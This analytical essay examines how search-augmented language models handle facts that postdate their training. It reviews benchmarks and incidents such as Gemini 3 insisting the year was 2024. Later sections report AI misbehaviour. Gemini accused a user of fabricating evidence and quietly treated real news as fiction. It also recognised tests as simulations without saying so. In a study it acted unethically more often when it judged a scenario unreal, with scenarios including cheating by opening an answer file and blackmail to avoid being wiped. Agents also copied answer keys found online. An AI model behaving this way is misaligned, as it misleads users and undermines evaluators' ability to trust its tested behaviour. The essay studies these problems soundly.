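Companies have reasons not to search for every question. Searches cost money, delay the answer, and can make some answers worse. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) found that search improved accuracy on questions that had an answer but made models worse at declining questions that had none. But search also helped with some facts that had not changed. In Kale's test on older facts, GPT-5's accuracy rose from 75.5% without search to 90.7% with it.

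Instead of searching for every question, the product could search whenever a question assumes an event that contradicts the model's memory, and deny the event only after searching. This narrower rule would cover the Maduro case. It would also have given the chatbot evidence for its denial when asked NPR's monastery question.

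## Search agents that look for what they already believe

ChatGPT probably denied Maduro's capture without searching, but a model that searches can also give its old answer. A search agent is a model that runs several searches and opens pages before it answers. It writes its own queries, so an outdated memory can lead it to pages that agree with that memory.

### How a guess can confirm itself

Suppose an agent has to find out which club the footballer plays for, and it remembers the old one. It searches for his name together with the old club's name. Because the query includes this guess, the search engine favours pages that contain both names, such as last season's match reports. The agent opens three of these pages, all genuine, sees the old club in each, and gives that as its answer.

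Their agreement is worth very little. Keep the earlier chance of 0.3 that he has moved since the cutoff. Suppose this query returns agreeing pages 95% of the time if he has stayed, and 90% of the time if he has left, because the old articles are still online. Then:

- he stayed and the pages agree: 0.7 × 0.95 = 0.665
- he left and the pages agree: 0.3 × 0.90 = 0.27

The search has raised the probability that he is still at the old club only from 70% to about 71%. If the agent instead searches for his current club and the year, old articles might mislead it only 10% of the time after a move. The probability that he has moved and the search still returns the old club then falls to 3%, so a result naming the old club raises the probability that he is still there to about 96%.

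Using memory to plan a search is not a mistake in itself. An agent that remembers the old club can check whether the club's current squad still includes him. An agent that remembers the league can read the league's list of summer transfers. Either search could show that he has gone. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) treats confirmation bias in choosing evidence separately from bias in interpreting it.

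### Answering browsing questions without a browser

In *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), researchers at the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu measured how much of search agents' success comes from memory. They started with BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find. In one question, the agent must identify a learning institution from clues that include a three-day event it held in 2002 and a graduation ceremony it held in 2003.

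The researchers removed the search tools and gave six models four attempts at each question, counting a question as solved if any attempt was right. MiniMax M2.5 solved 44.5% of the questions without tools and 73.0% with them, so it kept about 61% of its score. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 20.4% without tools and 69.8% with them, keeping about 29%. On a Chinese version of the benchmark, Kimi K2.6 solved 62.0% without tools.

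The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* reports that the researchers first removed the tools from eleven models. But they tested eleven models with tools on their new benchmark, and their main comparison on the older benchmarks covers six models.

Counting a question as solved if any of four attempts succeeds makes memory look more reliable than it is. A model with a 14% chance of answering each question correctly on each attempt would solve about 45% of the questions at least once in four attempts. MiniMax's accuracy on a single attempt could therefore be between about 14% and 44.5%. Smaller models remember much less. In *DeepStress* (2026), GPT-5 mini answered 2% of the questions in BrowseComp-Plus, a curated subset of BrowseComp, without search, and GPT-5 nano answered none.

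The researchers call the problem intrinsic knowledge dependence. An agent guesses an answer from memory, uses search mainly to confirm it, and fails when the fact it needs is not in its memory. The scores without tools show only that agents could often work this way, and some may reflect BrowseComp answers that have leaked onto the web. Two further experiments examined what the agents did when they could search.

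### Removing the evidence

BrowseComp-Plus comes with a library of documents, each labelled by whether it helps to answer a question. The researchers removed every document that supported a right answer and left the irrelevant and misleading ones. The agents could still search, but they could not find support. The table shows the share of questions solved in four attempts:

| Model | No tools | Search, with supporting documents removed |
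|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |

Every model did worse with this impaired search than with no search. The researchers conclude that the agents use search to confirm their guesses, and that a robust agent would have kept a plausible answer when the results were uninformative.

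A search agent has good reason to doubt a guess when a search finds no support for it. Suppose a guess has a 40% chance of being right, and a search would find support 80% of the time if the guess is right and 5% of the time if it is wrong. After a search that finds no support, the chance that the guess is right falls to about 12%. The agent should still prefer that guess to a worse one from a misleading page.

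The instructions also differed. The prompt without tools called for a "best educated guess", while the standard search prompt, which most of the models received, called for cross-checking credible sources. An agent following the search prompt might well refuse to give an answer it couldn't support.

The result also doesn't show agents sticking to what they remember. If they had, they would have kept their correct answers and scored about as well as they did without tools.

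### Where the queries come from

The researchers then traced where the key information in each query first appeared. In every model, more than half of the queries used information that first appeared in the model's own reasoning, not in a search result. The share rose above 60% in later rounds. When a search did return a document that supported the answer, the agents used it within the next three rounds only 24.7% to 32.2% of the time.

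The first of these measures doesn't separate good uses of memory from bad ones. BrowseComp questions describe their answers without naming them, so an agent often has to think of candidates before it can search. A query that tests a candidate, a query that can only support it, and a sound deduction from pages the agent had just read would all count as coming from the model.

### Planting a wrong guess

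In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) measured the effect of a guess more directly. They generated small collections of documents about invented people and events, so that the agents could not answer from memory. Then they asked questions such as who wrote the "Tannerholt Meridian Tables". In one version, the user added a wrong guess: "I believe the answer is Maren Corvane, but I'm not sure — can you check?"

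Each agent could make up to eight searches or page openings. Xiao and Yu compared 200 or nearly 200 pairs of runs per model to see whether the wrong guess kept the agent from finding, opening, or believing the opposing documents. The first three columns show how many percentage points each rate fell when the user supplied the guess. The last column shows how often agents that had opened an opposing document still appeared to give the user's answer.

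| Model | Right answers | Search returned opposing document | Agent opened opposing document | Gave the wrong guess after opening one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −43.5 | −55.5 | −55.0 | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | −42.0 | −41.0 | −42.5 | 0% |
| Qwen3-Next | −34.0 | −9.5 | −32.5 | 6% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −21.5 | −0.5 | −7.0 | 45% |
| GLM-5 | −21.2 | 0.0 | −1.5 | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −15.2 | 0.0 | −1.0 | 18% |

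The two GPT-5.6 models fit the footballer example. Their queries brought back fewer opposing documents, but Sol never gave the wrong guess after opening one. Qwen3-Next usually had an opposing document in its results but didn't open it. The other three models opened the documents about as often as before, or slightly less often, but still gave more wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 showed no detectable loss, so the problem isn't inherent in search agents.

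Part of the effect on the GPT-5.6 models comes from the search tool. It ranked documents by matching words, so a query that repeated the user's guess would bring up pages containing that name even if the agent had no preference for it. A web search engine that also matches meaning might favor those pages less.

A user's guess is also different from a memory. The agents may have trusted the user, and correct guesses from users generally improved the answers. When Xiao and Yu asked the models to state their own hypothesis first, the effects were smaller and less consistent. But these hypotheses were about invented people, so nothing in the models' memory supported them. A remembered fact about a real footballer would probably have a stronger influence, and repeating the experiment with facts that have changed since training would show how much stronger.

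Telling the agent to look for evidence against its leading answer had mixed results. The instruction raised Qwen3-Next's accuracy by 23.0 points, and the model opened opposing documents more often. GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30.1 points, although it opened opposing documents hardly any more often. MiniMax's rate of opening them rose by 7.0 points, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

### Questions about the last ninety days

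The Harbin and Xiaohongshu researchers wanted a benchmark where memory would not help. They chose obscure events from the previous 90 days in six databases covering news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports matches and earthquakes. They dropped any with an answer that might still change, such as a film's total takings.

Paid annotators turned these events into 335 questions that need several searches. One question points to an eight-minute film from March 2026 through clues about its two production companies, one of which is named after a 1970s budgeting method. Another starts from a 2026 software flaw but asks for the year of an older one, which is 2020. So the answer can be old, as long as finding it requires a recent fact.

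Three other people then tried to solve each question, and the researchers discarded it if any of them solved it within half an hour. Reviewers also looked for older pages that could replace the recent ones, and removed the question if they found enough.

Without tools, every model the researchers tested scored below 2% on the new questions. The next table gives average scores over four attempts with tools:

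| Model | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 72.1% | 43.2% | 28.9 |
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3% | 41.5% | 35.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3% | 41.4% | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 40.0% | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 61.4% | 38.3% | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4% | 37.6% | 13.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0% | 33.9% | 34.1 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 62.4% | 31.7% | 30.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 60.6% | 30.5% | 30.1 |
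| GLM 5.0 | 59.0% | 28.5% | 30.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4% | 28.0% | 32.4 |

The paper describes the drops as roughly 25 to 40 points, but both DeepSeek models lost less than 25. Harder questions don't seem to explain the drops, because people solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the new ones. The agents also finished many BrowseComp questions in a few steps, but rarely did so on the new questions.

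Memory is therefore a likely cause of the drop, but how much it contributed is uncertain. All the agents used the same search service, which may cover obscure new pages poorly. Without tools, MiniMax solved nearly twice as many BrowseComp-Plus questions as GLM 5.1, yet its score dropped slightly less on the new benchmark.

The researchers also claim that rankings on older benchmarks no longer reliably predict rankings on live search. They report a rank correlation of 0.74 between the two, where 1 would mean the same order. But the same three models lead both lists, and one model, DeepSeek v3.2, causes most of the disagreement. Without it, the scores in the table give a rank correlation of about 0.92.

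The absolute scores depend heavily on the software around the model. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 85.9% on BrowseComp, 19 points above its score here, and GPT-5.5 at 90.1%. The LiveBrowseComp tests left out the techniques that many products use to summarise earlier steps of a long search, which may explain some of the difference.

A second benchmark, *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), shows a similar gap. AI agents wrote its 800 questions in English and Chinese, and the answers depend on information that appeared after the start of 2026. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 46.2% with tools and 9.0% without them. People given two hours per question solved 22%.

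Both benchmarks mostly test facts that the models never learned, so they measure how agents search without relevant memories rather than how often agents confirm outdated ones. The checks on *EvoBrowseComp* may also have removed questions where agents confirmed outdated memories. Six models answered each question three times, and if more than 80% of the answers were the same wrong one, the researchers assumed the question had more than one right answer and discarded it. Models that share an outdated belief would also give the same wrong answer.

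### When the search results disagree

For *SealQA* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Virginia Tech wrote 254 questions that are hard because a search returns conflicting answers or no right answer. The hardest 111 make up a subset called SEAL-0. The researchers included a question in this subset only if several models, including GPT-4.1, failed it in all of 10 to 15 attempts, so those models score zero because of how the questions were selected.

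At its best reasoning setting, GPT-5 answered 15.3% of SEAL-0 questions correctly without search and 43.2% with it. GPT-5 mini went from 6.3% to 41.4%. GPT-5 got more than twice as many questions right from memory, but only two more with search.

Search results made some models less accurate. When the researchers pasted Google results into DeepSeek-R1's prompt, its accuracy on the full set fell from 22.4% to 11.0%. The drop was largest on facts that never change, where the model had done best from memory, and accuracy there fell from 32.9% to 15.2%. On facts that change within a year, accuracy rose from 6.2% to 7.8%.

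More reasoning did not reliably help. At low, medium and high reasoning settings, OpenAI's o3 scored 11.7%, 17.1% and 14.4% on SEAL-0, and the smaller o4-mini scored 6.3%, 5.4% and 4.5%. Pham and colleagues suspect that longer reasoning gives misleading search results more influence. The evidence for a decline is weak, because o3 answered only three fewer questions correctly at high than at medium, and o4-mini only two fewer at high than at low.

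People also found the questions hard. Five researchers with unlimited use of Google and 15 minutes per question averaged 38.8% on a sample of 50 questions, and the best scored 64.0%. Finding the right page is only part of the difficulty, since GPT-4.1 answered 48.0% of the full set correctly when given only a document that contained or implied the answer.

Later scores on SEAL-0 fall on both sides of GPT-5's 43.2%. *Seer* (2026) describes a method in which separate models help an agent choose its next step. The method raised the score of an open model with 397 billion weights from 31.5% to 40.5%. AnotherWrapper (2026), a website that collects published results, listed Kimi K2.5 first in August with 57.4%. Different developers may have used different search tools and graders, so that figure isn't directly comparable with GPT-5's. The questions have also been public since 2025, and Pham and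 colleagues say that Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi have used them, so newer models may score higher for reasons other than better searching.

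## Gemini 3's refusal to accept that it was 2025

An agent that searches only for what it remembers may never see evidence that contradicts its memory. Google's new model, Gemini 3 Pro, failed differently in November 2025, when users showed it true, recent evidence and it concluded that somebody had made the evidence up.

### Karpathy's conversation

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI and later ran AI at Tesla, tried Gemini 3 the day before its release on 18 November 2025. It rejected his statement that the year was 2025. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, a review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reprints Karpathy's account. Gemini kept making up reasons why Karpathy must be tricking it or playing an elaborate joke. When he showed it articles, images and real Wikipedia entries, it claimed that he had generated them with AI and described the supposed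 "dead giveaways". It also claimed that results from Google Image Search were fake, citing tiny details in the thumbnails.

Karpathy then realised that he had forgotten to turn on the Google Search tool. Once he turned it on, the model looked up the news and accepted the date. BusinessGhana quotes it as writing that it was suffering from "a massive case of temporal shock" and that "My internal clock was wrong". It apologised for gaslighting him and confirmed headlines he had already shown it, such as the delay of the video game Grand Theft Auto VI. It also expressed amazement that Nvidia was worth $4.54 trillion and that the Philadelphia Eagles had beaten the Kansas City Chiefs.

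This was one conversation, and the press accounts depend on Karpathy's thread about it. They disagree on small points. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) attributes the phrase "temporal shock" to Karpathy, while BusinessGhana attributes it to the model.

Both outlets say that Gemini thought it was 2024 because its training data ended that year. But Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* gives the knowledge cutoff as January 2025, and Gemini's surprise at the Eagles' Super Bowl win fits that date, since the game was in February. If the guide is right, the training data included at least a little text from 2025, which contradicted the model's belief about the year, but there may have been too little of it to matter.

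Karpathy suspected another cause, that he might have received an earlier version of the model with an out-of-date system prompt. If that prompt contained an old date, Gemini was giving its operator's information priority over a user's claim, which is often the right thing to do. The passage that Mowshowitz reprints doesn't include the prompt, so this remains a guess.

The model also had some reason to doubt the evidence itself. Anyone can paste in a fake article or doctor a screenshot, but users can't easily tamper with the product's own search results. That would explain why Gemini rejected the headlines at first but accepted them minutes later, after a search. If so, the problem was distrust of the user, and turning on search should fix it.

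### When the date and the search results didn't help

Other users had given the model the date, search results, or both, and it still treated the present as fictional. Alice Blair, whose report Mowshowitz quotes, asked Gemini 3 on the day of its release to edit her newsletter about recent events in AI. The system prompt gave the correct date, but the model's reasoning, which Google shows in lightly summarised form, described the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario with 2025 as the date". It also doubted that GPT-5 was a real model.

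Gemini then returned its editing suggestions without mentioning any of this. Blair found out that it had treated her journalism as fiction only because she read its reasoning. The mistake may be harmless for copy-editing, but if she had asked Gemini to check her facts, it might have checked only whether the article was internally consistent.

According to Mowshowitz, another user said that Gemini doubted the year in a substantial fraction of their sessions in Cursor, a programming tool, and sometimes also doubted web search results. Blair found that it would search to learn whether it was in a simulation, and often became more convinced that it was. This makes sense if the model already treats late 2025 as imaginary, because every true headline it finds would then seem to be part of the simulation.

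Gemini 3 Pro still had this habit three months later, in February 2026. When a user asked who led the US Department of War, it correctly named Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning treated 2026 news about Donald Trump's second term as satire or an alternate reality. When asked which language models led the field, it classed the newest ones in its search results as speculation about the future. The user found that it nearly always reached a sensible answer, after spending a lot of time and text treating the present as hypothetical.

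Gemini's mistake about the date sometimes makes its answers worse too. *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes a user converting a website with Antigravity, Google's programming tool. Gemini offered to add references for some claims about a war, but every link it supplied led to a missing page. It then explained why it thought 2026 was in the future. The ordinary Gemini app gave the same user several good, current links.

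The app's ability to look things up is a simpler explanation than the user's idea that Google might have tuned the coding model differently. In an earlier thread, *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*, a user found that Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right date in the app but insisted on May 2024 in AI Studio, Google's site for developers. Somebody replied that this was expected, because the app has tools for searching or finding the date. Another user in the thread showed the model a picture from a security camera and argued with it about the year. The model eventually accepted that the information came from 2025, but decided that it was still April 2024 and that the user was somehow sending the information back in time.

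*Gemini 2.5 Time dysfunction continues* reports an error that missing tools can't explain. Gemini 2.5 gave the current date as 3 April 2025. In the same reply, it criticised a document for treating the California fires of January 2025 as past, because January 2025 was "in the future". The model had both dates but put them in the wrong order. This mistake can be explained without supposing that the model suspected a trick or a simulation. It seems to have kept treating an earlier date as the present, despite having just stated the current one.

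### How a doubt becomes impossible to correct

Some illustrative numbers show why evidence failed in these conversations. Suppose a model gives only a 5% chance that it is late 2025 and a 95% chance that it is still 2024. If it is 2025, a user whom the model has contradicted will very probably produce real articles to prove it, say 90% of the time. If it is 2024, very few users would go to the trouble of faking a consistent set of news stories, images and encyclopaedia entries. Put that at one in a thousand. Then:

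- it is 2025 and the articles are real: 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045
- it is 2024 and the articles are fakes: 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.00095

The chance that it is 2025 rises to about 98%, so a few articles should be enough to overturn even a very strong starting belief.

If the model instead thinks that half of all conversations like this one are staged with invented documents, the second figure becomes 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, and the chance that it is 2025 rises only from 5% to about 9%. More articles hardly help, because someone staging a conversation can invent as many as they need. Search results don't help either if the model thinks the search engine is staged too.

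Gemini 3's initial belief about the date was also wrong. Developers have to finish training a model and test it before release, so the public can only use it after its training data ends. Gemini 3 Pro launched ten months after its stated cutoff. Even without evidence of the current date, a model should assume that months have passed since its cutoff, and probably more than a year.

A model can therefore get the date wrong, and it can separately overestimate how often people fake things. Either error could explain Karpathy's conversation. Blair's report suggests the second, since the prompt included the correct date.

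### Possible causes

The most basic explanation is that everything the model had read about late 2025 was written beforehand, as forecasts, schedules or fiction. Texts about GPT-5 from before the cutoff were rumours and predictions. A model trained on such material has a statistical reason to read an article about GPT-5's test scores as speculation, which fits the wording of Gemini's reasoning well. But every language model has a cutoff, and they don't all react this way, as Claude's search for news of Maduro's capture showed. The cutoff explains the tendency to treat newer information as speculation, but something in later training must determine whether a model acts on it.

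Blair suspects reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for outputs that score well on set tasks. Many such tasks are artificial, and if Gemini practised on a great many of them, it may have learned to assume that most of its inputs are tests. She speculates that this assumption raised its scores, so Google had no reason to remove it. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* confirms that the company used reinforcement learning data, but this is weak evidence for her explanation, since other developers use the method too.

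Better evidence comes from the transcripts in Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). Google's staff read some of the model's reasoning from the later stages of training and found emotional outbursts in situations that seemed contradictory or impossible, sometimes together with the thought that the environment might be unrealistic. In one transcript, the model wrote "My trust in reality is fading" and drew a little figure flipping a table. Google calls this early work and doesn't say how often such outbursts occurred, so the examples can't show how much of the model's later suspicion began in training.

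Google may also have trained Gemini on too much text about tests. Benchmark writers often put a canary string in their files, a unique marker that lets developers exclude them from training data. Mowshowitz argues that Google doesn't filter out documents with the string aggressively enough, and reports that Dave Orr confirmed that the company searches for the contents of the tests instead. Articles that discuss tests without copying them would pass such a filter, and a model could learn from them what a staged scenario looks like.

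Training against prompt injection could also contribute. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in a web page or document, hoping a model will follow them. Google's safety report lists training among its defences. A model trained to treat strange claims in retrieved text as suspect might treat surprising news the same way. Nobody has tested this link, and the training targets instructions rather than facts.

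Gemini 3's tendency to answer even when it doesn't know would make any of these causes worse. Mowshowitz cites a test of factual knowledge, AA-Omniscience, on which Gemini 3 Pro answered 53% of the questions correctly, well ahead of earlier models. When it didn't have the right answer, it gave a wrong one 88% of the time instead of declining, compared with 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 51% for GPT-5.1. A model that seldom declines to answer would be more likely to give Karpathy reasons why his articles were fake than to say that it couldn't check them. This explains the invented "giveaways" but not the belief that it was 2024.

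Google could separate these causes by giving the same true news from late 2025 to its saved copies of the model from different stages of training. If the model learned the habit from forecasts and fiction, it should show the habit before reinforcement learning starts, whereas a habit learned from the training tasks should grow during reinforcement learning.

Outside researchers could separate the effect of an article's date from the effect of its drama by showing the model dull, true news from after the cutoff, such as a local council's budget, and dramatic invented scenes dated 2023. If the date causes the doubt, the model should doubt the budget and accept the scenes, but if the model suspects a test, it should do the reverse. To check for distrust of users or of retrieved text, they could put the same article in the user's message in half the runs and in the search results in the other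 half. These tests need only access to the model and its reasoning, and a few hundred articles would be enough.

The reports so far don't settle any of this, because users published the conversations that struck them as odd and didn't count the ordinary ones. Blair's other figures are also hard to interpret. She asked Gemini for the probability that it was being evaluated, even during a casual programming task, and it gave answers between 10% and 65%. Asking the question suggests the possibility to the model, and the answers would be easier to interpret alongside answers from other models.

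### A staged scene or a real one

Developers test models for dangerous behaviour by putting them in invented situations. These tests are informative only if the model would act the same way in a real situation. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that a task is part of an evaluation, worries the people who run these tests because a model that notices a test might behave better than usual.

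Google found a number of transcripts in which Gemini 3 Pro clearly recognised that it was in a synthetic environment. In one test, the clock showed 6 a.m. on 22 November 2024, but an email the model had just sent was timestamped 8 a.m. The model reasoned that this "might be a simulation artifact" and carried on without mentioning it. Google found no examples of sandbagging, deliberately doing badly to appear less dangerous.

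A two-hour difference was enough to raise the idea of a simulation, so a date a year past the model's cutoff could easily do the same. Google set the fictional clock in its test a year behind the real one, to a time covered by the model's training data. If a tester sets a scenario in the present, Gemini may think the date is in the future and conclude that the scenario is fictional.

What happens next depends on the kind of fiction. A team at Google DeepMind that studies the inner workings of language models published a study of this in 2026. It used three sets of public tests:

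- 40 situations in which doing the task well conflicts with ethics, such as completing a clinic's patient records before an audit when some data is missing
- a number-guessing game with unreliable hints, in which the model can cheat by opening the file that holds the answer
- a story in which an AI learns that an executive is about to wipe it and could stop him by threatening to reveal his affair

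Another language model read Gemini's full reasoning and marked the runs in which it clearly took the situation for something other than what it claimed to be. Gemini behaved unethically in these runs almost as often as it did overall. The average hid large differences, which depended on what Gemini thought was going on:

| What Gemini took the situation for | Unethical actions compared with its overall rate |
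|---|---|
| A trap, such as an attempt to make it break its rules | Fewer |
| A test of its ethics or safety | Fewer |
| A puzzle or a test of ability | More |
| A simulation or role-play without real consequences | More |

In one run that the researchers classed as a simulation, Gemini reasoned that it could "just invent plausible dates since this is a simulation". This resembles the made-up references in Antigravity, where a real user wanted working links.

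The researchers say their study doesn't show that the perception caused the behaviour. They also chose these tests because Gemini's results on them were striking, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reliably behaved well. They had seen similar behaviour in at least one other model, Kimi K2.5. They cite evidence from Anthropic of the opposite pattern in Claude Opus, which misbehaved less when it said it was being tested, and more when researchers altered its internal states to make it say so less often.

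None of the three tests involved news from after the cutoff, so linking them to Karpathy's and Blair's conversations is an inference. It is a reasonable one, because a model that takes real news for a "fictional scenario" is treating the user's situation as the one in the bottom row of the table.

When a model mistakes real work for a simulation, this can affect both how well a developer's tests predict its behavior and how it treats users. Suppose a model acts badly in 10% of the situations it takes for simulations and in 2% of those it takes for real. If it recognizes 80% of a developer's tests as simulations, it will act badly in 8.4% of them. If it mistakes only 10% of its real work for a simulation, it will act badly in 2.8% of that work, and the tests will have overstated the rate by a factor of three. If it mistakes 80% of its real work for a simulation, the tests will be accurate,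 but users will face the same 8.4% rate of bad behavior.

The same calculation shows how a model can look safer than it is. If it behaves well because it thinks the tests are testing its ethics, the rates swap, and it would act badly in 3.6% of the tests and 9.2% of its real work. According to the DeepMind team, when Gemini 3.1 Pro, the successor to Gemini 3 Pro, noticed that a scene was contrived, it mostly took it for a safety test or a puzzle, and less often for a simulation or a trap. Its test results could therefore overstate its bad behavior in some scenes and understate it in others.

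To measure this suspicion, a developer could run each test twice, once with a date before the model's training cutoff and once with today's date, and compare how often the model doubts the scene and how it then behaves. The developer could also count the same doubts in ordinary conversations. The DeepMind team mainly recommends making tests more realistic, but that can only help so much with a model that doubts real newspapers.

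Google's safety thresholds don't adequately cover the risks of a model mistaking the year. They include situational awareness, which Google defines as the ability to work out and use relevant details of one's deployment setting, and the year is a basic detail. Gemini 3 Pro passed 3 of 11 challenges in that area. Google considers the low score reassuring because a model that doesn't understand its situation is less able to deliberately undermine human control. But a model that gets the year wrong is also more likely to act carelessly because it thinks nobody real will be affected.

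### What developers tell the model

Google has published text that developers can add to a system prompt. Tabbit, a third-party site, reproduces the version for Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller and faster model. One passage tells the model to follow the current date it is given when writing search queries, and adds "Remember it is 2026 this year." Another gives its knowledge cutoff as January 2025. Google evidently knew that the model would otherwise search as if it were an earlier year.

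A hard-coded year goes out of date every January, so Tabbit advises developers to have their software fill in the year. The cutoff in the instructions has not changed, and Google's *Panduan Developer Gemini 3*, a later edition of the developer guide in Indonesian, still lists January 2025 for both Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Anyone using these models in 2026 therefore needs them to accept a year or more of unfamiliar events.

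The instruction about the date covers how the model should write its queries but not how it should treat the results. Gemini could follow it, search for news from 2026, and still treat what it found as fiction, as it did for the user who asked about the Department of War. Blair's system prompt also had the right date. The two passages give the model the start and end of the gap, but it still has to infer that real events happened in between.

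Anthropic seems to have dealt with this differently. A reported system prompt for Claude named Trump's inauguration, a real event from after the training cutoff. This makes it harder for the model to treat that period as imaginary, but it doesn't prepare the model for other events after the cutoff.

A fuller instruction could say that the model's knowledge is probably more than a year old, that search results about later events usually describe real ones, and that surprising news is normal after such a gap. It should not tell the model to believe whatever it finds, because when Wallat and colleagues added the date and cutoff to their prompts, the two gpt-oss models accepted more invented updates as well as more true ones. The model would still need to identify the few fake articles by comparing independent sources, instead of looking for signs of fakery in a thumbnail.

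## Unchanged weights, changing search results

Gemini 3 accepted the date within minutes once Karpathy turned on its search tool, although its weights had not changed. ChatGPT denied Maduro's capture on a Saturday and confirmed it the following Monday, probably with the same weights. A model that reads the web can answer the same question differently when the web changes, which affects its test scores as well as its users.

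### Completing abstracts with an older web

Xian, Cui and colleagues (2025, REALM workshop), in *Measuring temporal effects of agent knowledge by date-controlled tool use*, kept the models fixed and varied how much of the web they could see. The agent helped write scientific abstracts by filling in missing words. The researchers randomly hid half or three-quarters of the words in abstracts of breakthrough papers, many of them from the journal *Science*'s yearly top-ten lists. The agent could search Google before filling the gaps, and could fall back on its own knowledge if the results were useless.

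Google returned only pages from before a set date, which was three years before the paper came out, at publication, or three years after. The researchers then measured how close the completed abstract was in meaning to the real one, with 1 for an identical meaning. These are the scores with half the words hidden:

| Model and year of the papers | Search ends 3 years before publication | Search ends at publication | Search ends 3 years after |
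|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2003 | 0.764 | 0.689 | 0.677 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, 2015 | 0.659 | 0.779 | 0.774 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2003 | 0.889 | 0.887 | 0.886 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2015 | 0.833 | 0.879 | 0.871 |
| GPT-4o, 2003 | 0.911 | 0.931 | 0.944 |
| GPT-4o, 2015 | 0.928 | 0.912 | 0.928 |

When its search ended three years too early, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored no better on the 2015 papers than an abstract with its gaps left empty, which scored about 0.66. On the 2003 papers, the same early limit gave it its best score. GPT-4o scored between 0.91 and 0.94 throughout. Switching from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o raised the score by 0.13 to 0.27, more than any change of date did.

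If newer pages helped, the scores should rise from left to right. Including the tests with three-quarters of the words hidden, the score was higher with the latest date than with the earliest in six of twelve comparisons, lower in five and the same in one. The researchers are right that the effect shrinks in more capable models, but its direction looks like noise. Each score is based on few papers, since the *Science* list for 2015 supplied only 12.

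GPT-4o probably did so well with an outdated web because it could rely on its memory of the papers, which were famous and had come out years before OpenAI trained the models. Search results that ended in 2012 were therefore older than the model's memory, whereas when somebody asks a chatbot about the news, the search results are newer. The researchers' data set runs to 2024, so they could repeat the test on papers the models had never seen.

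One agent took the date limit on its search tool as a limit on what it was allowed to remember. It had an abstract about the Denisovans, an extinct human group identified from remains in a Siberian cave, but its search tool only returned results from before the discovery. When the search found nothing, the agent reasoned that the discovery must have come after 2004 and decided to use only general knowledge from before that year, such as what people then knew about ancient DNA. Other agents instead tried to reset the date, until the researchers added an instruction forbidding it.

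In a second test, the agent had to choose among search tools that each covered one year. By default it chose the latest year. The researchers then added step-by-step instructions to think about which period mattered for the topic. These raised GPT-4 Turbo's score in all four comparisons, by 0.01 to 0.08, but lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's in three, by 0.09 to 0.19. (The fourth comparison for GPT-3.5 Turbo repeats four figures from the first test exactly, which is probably a copying error.) Searching the latest year makes sense for news but not for a paper from 2003, and only the stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, could use the instructions to distinguish such cases.

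### When the answer key is online

Live web search can also raise a model's test score while the model stays the same. Researchers publish many benchmarks with their answers, so an agent with a search tool may find the answer key during the test. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. They ran three Perplexity search agents on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions written by experts, and on two older sets, SimpleQA and GPQA. They flagged a question whenever the agent retrieved a copy of the benchmark from Hugging Face, a site where researchers share data.

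The agents found copies of about 3.4% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, 1.0% to 1.2% of those in SimpleQA and 1.9% to 4.2% of those in GPQA. In one log, an agent worked out an answer, saw that the published key differed, and gave the key's answer. That was reasonable because the key was right, but it meant the question no longer tested the agent's reasoning.

The flagged questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on them fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, the copies had added only about half a point to the overall score on Humanity's Last Exam, which would matter only when comparing nearly tied models.

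But other sites also carry the answers, in papers, blogs and mirrors. To estimate their effect, the researchers limited the search to pages dated before each benchmark's release. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA were lower than with the whole web, most visibly for Perplexity's Deep Research agent on the exam. The limit made almost no difference on GPQA, because the agents could answer most of those questions without searching. Some of the drop may have come from losing newer pages that explain a topic better, rather than from losing copied answers. The date filter was also imperfect because some pages have no date.

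Search agents differ in how easily they can find test answers online. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page. Han and colleagues think this may be because the agents' tools couldn't read the site's data set previews. So when two search agents get different scores, one of them may have had better access to the answers.

### Old pages with new information

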